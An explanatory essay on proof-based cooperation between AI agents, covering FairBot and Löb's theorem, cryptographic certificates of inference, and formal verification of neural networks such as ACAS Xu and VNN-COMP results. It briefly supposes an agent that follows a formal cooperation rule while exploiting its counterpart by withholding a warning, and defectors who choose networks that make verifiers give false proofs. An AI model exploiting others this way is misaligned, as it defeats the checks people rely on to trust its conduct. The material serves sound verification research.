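Against FairBot, a trace no longer works as a proof that the model cooperates. A trace of the network accepting a certificate contains the certificate's text, so it is longer than the certificate. But the certificate has to show that FairBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the model cooperates. If the certificate shows this by including the trace, the certificate must also be longer than the trace, which is impossible.

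Löb's theorem gets around this, as it does for two FairBots. But it applies only if the model provably satisfies the fairness condition, at least when X is FairBot. The weights determine whether the network accepts a proof, so the obvious way to prove the condition is to show that the network accepts every valid proof it could receive.

This is a very different kind of specification from local robustness, where the allowed inputs lie within a small distance of a given example. Here a proof checker defines the set of inputs. Two valid proofs of the same sentence may have almost no text in common, while a valid proof and an invalid one may differ by a single symbol. Unexploitability pulls the other way, because the network must never accept a bogus proof from a defector. A network that accepts everything satisfies the fairness condition, and one that rejects everything is unexploitable. To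 have both properties and still cooperate with FairBot, the network has to do roughly what a correct proof checker does. (Ordinary code around the network could check the proofs instead, which changes what has to be proved about the weights.)

PrudentBot also loses its advantage against this more careful model, because proving that the model defects against DefectBot now requires showing that the network rejects every candidate proof within the budget.

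### Proof length, not undecidability

By a well-known theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever return C. The theorem does not rule out proofs about complex AI systems, though it is sometimes taken to, because it concerns arbitrary programs, including ones that never stop. A network answers one prompt in a fixed number of steps. Duclaux and colleagues likewise admit only programs that halt against each other.

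Even the fairness condition could in principle be checked case by case for a network that reads prompts of limited length, by writing out a trace for each possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and room for 4,096 of them, there are about 10^18,453 prompts. A much shorter proof might exist that uses the structure of the weights to cover many prompts at once, but nobody has one for a model of this size.

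The condition may also be false, in which case no proof budget is large enough to prove it. A model that judges 99.99% of proofs correctly can still fail it, because one valid proof that the network rejects can be enough for a counterexample.

Critch's theorem guarantees cooperation for all budgets above some threshold, but a network with a fixed prompt length can only read proofs up to that length. If the threshold exceeds that length, the theorem doesn't apply.

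### A worked proof budget

At 8 bits per weight, the model's code is ℓ ≈ 5.6 × 10^11 symbols long. Critch's condition G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), with f(k) = log k · log log k as in the earlier example, then requires G(ℓ) to exceed 6ℓ log ℓ (using base-2 logarithms), or about 1.3 × 10^14 symbols. This bound is about a hundredth of the length of the trace.

This figure assumes that the proof expansion function is linear. The requirement rises above 10^188 symbols if the function is instead the degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues proved as an upper bound.

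Even 1.3 × 10^14 understates the difficulty, because the formula leaves out the threshold for k. The proof in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* uses the proofs that both agents are fair, and works only once f(k) exceeds their combined length. A proof about the model has to contain the model's code, so it has at least 5.6 × 10^11 symbols. For log k · log log k to exceed that, k must be above 2^(16 billion), a budget no computer could ever use. A faster-growing f lowers this threshold but requires a larger G. For example, if f(k) is the square root of k, G(ℓ) must exceed 6 · 2^(ℓ/2).

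Much of this budget is needed only because the theorem covers every pair of budgets above the threshold, however unequal. If both agents have the same budget k, the simpler bounded Löb theorem is enough, with f(k) equal to a fixed fraction of k. With linear proof expansion, k then only has to be a moderate multiple of the length of the fairness proofs. So the budget depends mainly on the length of the shortest proof of the network's fairness, which is known only to be at least the length of the weights.

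### When the counterpart is also a list of weights

If the counterpart is a second model of the same size, the first model can't read its code, because the weights don't fit in the context window. A window of ten million tokens, at one token per weight, would hold only one weight in 7,000. Even if all the weights fit, the first model might not be able to work out what they compute.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about such partial views. Suppose each player can replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player wants. Then, if nobody randomizes, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give testing as an example. If the opponent only sees how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program can do anything on other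 inputs. A player whose opponent sees only one weight in 7,000 can probably do much the same by retraining the other weights.

The model could instead receive a short fingerprint of the counterpart's weights, such as a 256-bit hash, together with a proof about the program that has this fingerprint. But there are vastly more possible weight files than fingerprints, so many files share each fingerprint. Presumably some of them cooperate and others defect, which makes the statement "every program with this fingerprint cooperates" false. A proof in arithmetic therefore has to refer to the actual weights, and the proof checker has to read them even if the model does not.

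Another approach, in *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), uses no proofs and lets each player's behaviour depend directly on the other's parameters. In the simplest version, each player i chooses one number θᵢ and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the opponent's number and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ determines how strongly a player responds to the opponent's number. Each player then adjusts their number step by step to increase their own payoff.

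Starting near θ = 0, both players move towards cooperation if γ exceeds a threshold, which is 1/3 for the payoffs used here. Above it, a player that raises its own number also raises the opponent's probability of cooperating by enough to make up for the payoff it gives up. In a version with a small neural network, the players reached high joint payoffs if the coupling started above the threshold. When the coupling started at zero and had to be learned, training often failed to find it.

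The coupling takes the place of the proof that FairBot relies on, but in the simplest version it is a rule of the game that neither player can drop. The result therefore describes learning under that rule and gives no protection against an opponent who doesn't follow it. Todorov and colleagues list replacing full access to parameters with certifiable properties as a topic for future work.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

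Cryptographers have found a way to make the proof of the one-input statement far shorter. The party that runs the model first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then produces a certificate that these weights give a certain output on a certain prompt. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, anyone trying to forge such a certificate has only a negligible chance of success. Checking a certificate usually takes much less work than repeating the computation, and the checker may not need the weights.

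Solberg's system *Sable* (2026) illustrates where the saving comes from. Its core is the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a claimed sum of 2^n terms in n rounds. The terms are the values of a polynomial g in n variables at all points whose coordinates are 0 or 1.

1. The prover leaves one variable free, sums over all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum.
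3. The verifier replaces the free variable with a random number. This gives a new claim about a sum with one variable fewer.
4. After n rounds, only a single value of g is left to check.

If the original claim is false, the verifier accepts the proof with probability at most nd/|F|, where d is the degree of g in each variable and |F| is the number of values the random numbers can take. For a billion terms (n = 30), degree 2 and Solberg's |F| of about 2^124, this bound is below 2^−118.

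Most multiplications in a neural network are terms in long sums, so the certificate doesn't have to list them individually. A model with 32.5 billion weights performs some 32 billion multiplications per token, but Solberg's prover commits to only about 20 million intermediate values for each token.

Progress has been fast. The system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes about 22 seconds to prove an inference of GPT-2, which has 0.12 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) ran a model of exactly the size considered here.

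| System and model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | one inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token) | one output token for each of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB per prompt | not given by Solberg |
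| Lim and Yong, Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts of the computation | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | 46 s |

In the 70-billion-weight run, Lim and Yong's system commits to the values at the boundaries between all 163 parts, but proves only the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the 161 parts between the first and last is wrong, the chance that the sample includes it is 3/161, or under 2%, so FairBot could hardly rely on the result.

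A full proof nonetheless looks feasible. At Solberg's rate for 4,096 tokens, 0.69 picoseconds per weight and token, proving a run of that length on a model with 70 billion weights would take about 200 seconds. FlashProve already handles a larger model, though that model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. By default, FlashProve's certificate covers only the highest-scoring token after the prompt, which is the kind of token the one-input statement is about.

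Solberg's proofs don't hide the weights, and after about 19,000 of them a recipient could reconstruct the whole model. This would be a serious defect for a company with a secret model, but here the players exchange weights anyway. The recipient does need to know the entire prompt, because a hidden instruction at the front would change the statement being proved.

### An argument is not a proof in arithmetic

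If PA is sound, no PA proof of a false sentence exists. Certificates like Solberg's are what cryptographers call arguments. Accepted certificates for false claims almost certainly exist, but finding one takes an unrealistic amount of computation. Solberg puts the soundness error at 2^−103, and an attacker's chance of success grows in proportion to the number of hashes they compute. After 2^60 hashes, that chance is at most 2^−43, about one in nine trillion, provided that the hash function behaves like a random one.

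A cryptographic certificate is good enough in practice for the one-input statement, but the original FairBot could not safely use one. It searches through all strings up to some length, so it would eventually find a forged certificate and cooperate with a defector. FairBot must instead consider only certificates that somebody gives it, and rely on that person lacking the computing power to forge one.

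The Löbian argument doesn't carry over so easily. In it, □φ means that a proof of φ exists, but we can infer almost nothing from the existence of an accepted certificate. We need to know whether a party with limited computing power could have found it, and none of the bounded versions of Löb's theorem discussed so far covers this notion. The certificates in the table also concern particular computations, whereas the fairness condition and unexploitability apply to all counterparts.

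Certificates could still make a long PA proof easier to send, though someone would first have to find the proof. Checking a proof is a computation, so the sender could provide a short certificate that a proof checker had accepted a petabyte-long proof.

### Exact arithmetic in the deployed system

All of this assumes that the model computes a definite function. Rounding makes that doubtful for any network, and Solberg adds that a language model's results also vary with the number of requests processed together. A small difference can change which token scores highest, which can then change all the tokens after it.

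Sable solves this by replacing the model with a version that uses only integers and has a fixed rule for every rounding. The operator then has to run that version, which differs slightly from the original. Its highest-scoring token matches the original 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Lim and Yong measured about 85% for their integer version of a smaller model. When a single token decides between C and D, a proof about the integer version may not hold for the original.

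The integer version also has no defined output when an intermediate value gets too large. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 adversarial sequences, but these tests don't prove that none exists. A statement about all counterparts therefore has to cover any inputs that cause this, for instance by counting a missing answer as defection.

Lim and Yong also point out that their constraints allow a small range of values at certain steps, and that they have not proved that every value in the range leads to the same output. A certificate could therefore be valid under the constraints even though the exact computation gives a different output.

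*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead produces proofs for models as companies serve them, in their usual floating-point formats. So far this takes much longer. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

The operator might also not run the model they disclosed. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower precision, compressed memory, pruned weights and altered prompts as common changes that can affect the output without the user knowing. A certificate for each answer would reveal these changes, unlike a single certificate issued before deployment.

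### What "cooperate" means over months

In Critch's theorems, "cooperate" is one of two possible outputs, so it needs no further definition. It does need one when the players are AI agents that act over a long period. For example, two companies' agents might use the same computing cluster for three months, where cooperating means leaving the other side its fair share.

Part of what cooperation means here is easy to formalize. For example, a rule could forbid either agent to use more than half of the machines in any hour while the other has work waiting. But an agent could follow this rule and still take advantage of the other, say by failing to pass on a warning about a faulty disk. If the formal definition allows this, a proof of "cooperation" doesn't protect the other company from the loss it wanted to avoid. Yet probably no useful agent would satisfy a definition that forbids everything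 either side might resent. The literature on proof-based cooperation offers no definition for conduct of this kind.

Allen and colleagues note that a certificate can show that an output came from a given program and input, but not that the program does what people intended or that the input was true. For example, proving that a weather report came from a particular website doesn't prove that the report is accurate. An agent on a shared cluster depends on many such reports.

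Even with a perfect definition, proving the statement for one input is not enough, because what the agent does next month depends on what it observes until then. With just two possible observations per hour, there are about 10^650 possible histories over three months. Knowing in advance that the agent will cooperate requires a proof that covers all of them, and that proof no longer applies if the company updates the weights in the meantime.

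Certificates of inference can still help while the two sides interact. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so one such certificate per hour for three months would cost about 140 dollars. Each side could confirm that the other's decisions came from the disclosed weights, and stop cooperating if they didn't. This would be cooperation under the threat of retaliation, which is impossible in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because the game is played only once.

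## A collision-avoidance network: how a verifier proves what a small network does

Researchers have proved how some small neural networks will act across a whole range of situations, but nobody has done this for a large language model. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes neural networks that approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves properties of an early prototype made of 45 such networks.

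### The networks and two of their properties

Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network returns a score for each of five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

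Before the networks existed, engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still leaves gaps between the situations tried. Katz and colleagues instead checked ten properties that each cover a continuous region. In words, two of them are:

- Property 3: if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- Property 5: the network advises "strong right" when an intruder is close by and coming from the left.

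As inequalities, with distances in feet, angles in radians (counter-clockwise) and speeds in feet per second:

| | Property 3 | Property 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400 |
| Angle to intruder | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4 |
| Intruder's heading | ψ ≥ 3.10 | −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005 |
| Own speed | at least 980 | 100 to 400 |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 | 0 to 400 |
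| Required scores | "clear" is higher than at least one other score | "strong right" is lower than all other scores |

Both properties describe what the network does in every situation of a certain kind, so they are closer in form to "it cooperates whenever the following holds" than local robustness is. Local robustness only means that the answer stays the same near one example, so a network that wrongly advises "clear of conflict" at some point can still be robust there.

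However, the regions are small. Property 3 covers roughly one forty-millionth of the full input range by volume. Property 7 comes closest to a claim about all situations: one of the networks, used when vertical separation is large, never advises a strong turn, whatever its five inputs. Each region is also easy to describe, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The fairness condition has no such description, because a proof checker determines which inputs count. These properties also don't imply that the aircraft stay apart. Proving that would also require a model of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

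### Two cases for every unit

Each hidden unit multiplies each of the previous layer's values by a weight, sums the products, and adds a constant. If the result is b, the unit outputs max(0, b). This is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is active if b ≥ 0, when it outputs b, and inactive if b ≤ 0, when it outputs 0.

Both cases are linear, so if we fix the case for every unit, the whole network becomes a linear function of its inputs. We can then use linear programming, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to find out whether any input breaks the property. This is fast even for thousands of variables. But 300 units allow 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90, so a verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them one at a time.

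### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.25.

The simplest method calculates an interval of possible values for each unit in turn. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2, h₂ lies between 0 and 2. So y lies between −2 and 1. This range is correct but doesn't prove the property, because the method doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same inputs.

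**Linear relaxation.** A better method encloses the bent graph of each ReLU between straight lines, and keeps the bounds as formulas in x₁ and x₂. The input of h₁ runs from −1 to 1, and over this range the graph never rises above the line joining its two endpoints:

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

From below, a ReLU's output is at least c times its input for any slope c between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2, h₂ ≥ (2x₁ − x₂)/2. Subtracting gives

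y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (2x₁ − x₂)/2 = (1 − x₁)/2 ≤ 0.5.

The x₂ terms have cancelled, which improves the bound from 1 to 0.5, but this is still too high. No other slope helps, because at x₁ = x₂ = 0 the lines allow h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.

**One case split.** Now treat the two cases of the first unit separately.

- If it is inactive, h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is never negative, y ≤ 0.
- If it is active, h₁ = x₁ − x₂. Since h₂ is at least 2x₁ − x₂, y ≤ (x₁ − x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ ≤ 0.

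Every input falls under one of these cases, so the property holds. The second unit needed no split.

Verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound. They calculate bounds, stop if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split the problem and repeat on each part. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that the tree of subproblems can grow exponentially, and that recalculating the bounds after each split limits its growth. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, tunes slopes like c automatically and calculates bounds on graphics processors. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of splitting a unit. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT does this on smaller networks. Input splitting suits ACAS Xu, which has 300 units but only five inputs.

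### Reluplex in 2017, and the same networks today

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could only handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight simple ACAS Xu problems, the general-purpose solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none within four hours, while Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. It searches for an input that breaks the property, temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to disagree with its input and then repairing the disagreement. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds settled all the others.

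| Property | Networks | Result | Total time, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear" at most 1500 | 45 | proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situations: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead, approaching: not "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 hours |
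| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Near intruder, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
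| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, a disagreement with the original table, which the researchers planned to remove by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were harmless. They reflected the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers decided was acceptable. Only a person who knew the system's purpose could tell that the specification was wrong in this case.

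The 41 proofs of property 1 took 2.7 hours each on average. Current verifiers are much faster, partly because of better hardware. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists most ACAS Xu times as between 1 and 30 seconds per problem, and the fastest tool often needed little more than a second. The 2026 competition set a limit of 116 seconds for each of its 186 standard ACAS Xu problems. It also added two sets of ACAS Xu problems in a format that can express relations between several networks, or between several runs of one network. Katz and colleagues had tried to prove one such property, that similar inputs always get similar scores, by placing two copies of a network side by side, but they succeeded only for small networks.

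### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time.

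Checking a counterexample is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, they turned a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements be true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This is 1 if at least one of the three q's is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A few extra units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found flaws in both halves of the original proof and repaired them.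 It also showed that the hardness comes from the number of ReLUs and persists even for very restricted classes of small networks.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so we can't infer from it how hard a given network is to verify. If interval bounds fix every unit as active or inactive, a single linear program decides the property, however many units there are. For property 3, Reluplex made an average of 1,240 splits per network, far fewer than 2^300. But other trained networks may be harder to verify than the ACAS Xu networks.

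This matters less in a game with readable programs, because a player who wants to be recognised as a cooperator can choose a network that is easy to verify. Submitting a deliberately intractable network gains a player nothing against FairBot, which defects when it finds no proof.

NP-completeness also affects how long proofs must be. As Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, if every true property of this kind had a proof whose length was polynomial in the size of the problem, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the two differ, some networks have a true property whose shortest proof is extremely long. A statement about one input avoids this problem because an execution trace can prove it, and the trace is never much longer than the computation itself.

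### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier's answer is only as reliable as its code, which is usually complicated and tuned for speed. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they need a certificate to check a report that no counterexample exists.

The proof by hand above is a tree with one split, and in each branch it adds up a few inequalities until they contradict the claim that y exceeds 0.25. Isac and colleagues made the verifier Marabou produce proofs of this form. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers, one for each equation of the network. A checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds the results, and confirms that no values within the bounds can satisfy the sum. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a leaf's linear constraints are contradictory. The checker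 also confirms that the splits cover every case.

Out of 180 ACAS Xu problems, Marabou reported that the property held in 113. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took about a third as long as finding them. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each. In 77 leaves the multipliers did not produce a contradiction, probably because of rounding errors. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then showed, in less than 20 seconds per leaf, that all 77 were contradictory, which confirmed Marabou's answers despite the errors in some of its proofs.

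The proofs also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds that Marabou derives along the way. Storing all of them makes the proofs very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 302,021 lists of multipliers per ACAS Xu proof. The verifier ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 problems. Removing lemmas that the final proof didn't use or didn't need cut the average to 52,890 lists and the checking time from 66 to 8 seconds. The simplest version of this method ended the memory failures, but 29 problems then reached the five-hour time limit.

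A shortened proof would take up roughly 250 MB, about 5,000 times the size of the network, if every number in its lists were stored at 8 bytes. This assumes about 600 numbers per list, one for each equation. Many of them are zero, so the real figure is probably lower. An execution trace for a single input would take up about 1.3 MB, at the 100 symbols per line assumed earlier. A proof that covers infinitely many situations therefore takes up at most about as much space as 200 traces.

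Marabou's certificates are one of several kinds. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) also lists solutions to a relaxed version of the whole problem, finite covers of the input region with a bound for each piece, and enclosures that the verifier carries forward through the network layer by layer. But few verifiers output evidence that others can check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues counted only "a handful of attempts" by late 2025, and the fast competition times above don't include producing such evidence.

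The checker can also have bugs, though it is a much simpler program. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs written in Imandra, a language that makes it possible to prove the checker correct. *TorchLean* (2026) does something similar in Lean for interval bounds and linear relaxations. Its checker recalculates each step and accepts a certificate only if the numbers match.

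### When the proof is right and the aircraft is wrong

Rounding can enter at two points, and a remedy for one does not help with the other.

The verifier's calculations may be inexact. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these precautions increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. Certificates solve this problem if the checker uses exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes.

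The network's calculations are inexact as well, and Szász and colleagues stress that exact verification doesn't help with this unless the deployed network also computes exactly. Suppose the second unit of the example network also adds 2^24 and then subtracts it again:

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 2^24 − 2^24).

The network is unchanged in exact arithmetic, so the proof that y never exceeds 0.25 still holds there. When the network runs in single precision with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, evaluating each expression from left to right, the first unit gives 0.5. In the second, 1 + 2^24 rounds to 2^24, so h₂ is 0 after the subtraction. The output is y = 0.5, twice the proved limit.

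Ordinary networks have less extreme weights, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed images that contradicted the guarantees of verifiers for image classifiers. To decide which proposed counterexamples count, the 2026 competition runs each one in one fixed version of one program. If the output breaks the property only within an error tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that proposed it still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this procedure cannot settle borderline cases independently of the software.

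One response is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In the basic setting, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, PeSCo, wrongly declared 10 properties true, the kind of error that would let a defector exploit FairBot.

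Proving a stronger property of the ideal network may be easier. If the proof shows that the winning score is always ahead by some margin, and a separate calculation shows that rounding can never change the scores by that much, then the running network gives the same advice. Standard error formulas bound the effect of rounding for every order of addition. In the example with 2^24, the bound is larger than the margin, so the proof attempt correctly fails.

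## The 2025 and 2026 verification competitions: how large and how general the proofs are

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and five inputs. The best evidence of how much larger a network verifiers can now handle comes from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, which began in 2020.

### Rules and scoring

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe rules meant to make very different tools comparable. All tools read networks and specifications in the same two file formats. The organisers run them on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with either ordinary processors or a graphics processor. Teams must fix their settings before they see the final test problems. A benchmark is a set of related problems whose time limits may total at most six hours.

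A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and -150 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right.

For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof goes unnoticed. Kaulen and colleagues list requiring certificates for such claims as a longer-term goal.

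### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. Of the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The 124 problems it missed all involved image classifiers. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, lists α,β-CROWN as the winner of every competition from 2021 to 2025.

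It won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 photographs, the share it solved rose from 64.5% to 80% within a year. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which calculates bounds but never splits a problem into cases, still solved 1,551, so nearly half of the problems are easy by current standards.

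The wrong answers matter more for FairBot, because a single false proof can make it cooperate with a defector. In 2025 the organisers first noticed that rounding could make a counterexample violate a property on one machine but not on another. They published two rankings, one with exact checks of counterexamples and one with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, SobolBox had 437 wrong answers, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17, PyRAT 2 and α,β-CROWN none.

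SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling inputs and refining the most promising ones. If it finds none, it may report that a property holds without having proved it. On a language benchmark with 30 inputs, it reported 816 properties as true, but 403 of them were false. All 19 of NNV's errors were on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where it reported 190 of 200 properties as true. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

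Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests soundness directly, using 50 problems with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of these false properties, and CORA did so for 18. Both tools received points for these false results in the ranking with exact checking. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but its developers had also built the problems.

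In 2026 the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN as wrong or lacking a counterexample. Agate had 955, after a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Even a very low error rate on these benchmarks wouldn't make a verifier safe for FairBot to use, because a defector chooses its own network and can look for one on which the verifier fails.

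### Local robustness

Many of the competition's problems ask for local robustness. Let N_j(x) be the score that a network gives to class j for the input x, and let x₀ be an input that it assigns to class c. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every other class j and every x such that |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Here i indexes the numbers that make up the input. Each may change by up to ε, independently of the others, so the allowed inputs form a small box around x₀.

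One benchmark uses 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Each pixel has three colour values, so an input is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The radius is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 shades. If the network classifies a photograph as a frog, a proof of local robustness guarantees that it will still answer "frog" when every colour value moves up or down by up to one shade. The proof covers about 10^1466 different image files, far more than anyone could test, but a person could hardly tell any of them from the original. There are about 10^7398 possible files of this size, and the proof does not cover a second photograph of the same frog.

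### What the solved problems cover

These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the 2025 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs covered by each problem | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | changes to between one and all of 150,528 colour values | same class | 18 of 18 (17 proofs) |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | small changes to all 9,408 colour values | same class | 175 of 200 (137 proofs) |
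| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 to all 3,072 colour values | same class | 125 of 200 (125 proofs) |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | a box in 30 dimensions around variants of one sentence | the sentence belongs to the "positive" class | 1,080 of 1,080 (433 proofs) |
| cersyve, control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | every state within fixed limits, in 2 to 6 dimensions | the system stays safe | 12 of 12 (6 proofs) |

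The shares of problems solved depend partly on how the proposers chose them. For TinyImageNet and ViT, the proposers removed images that a simple method could handle, and for ViT they also removed images for which a search found a counterexample. So the 62.5% that the verifier solved is a share of the hard cases, and the share of all photographs that have a proof could be higher or lower.

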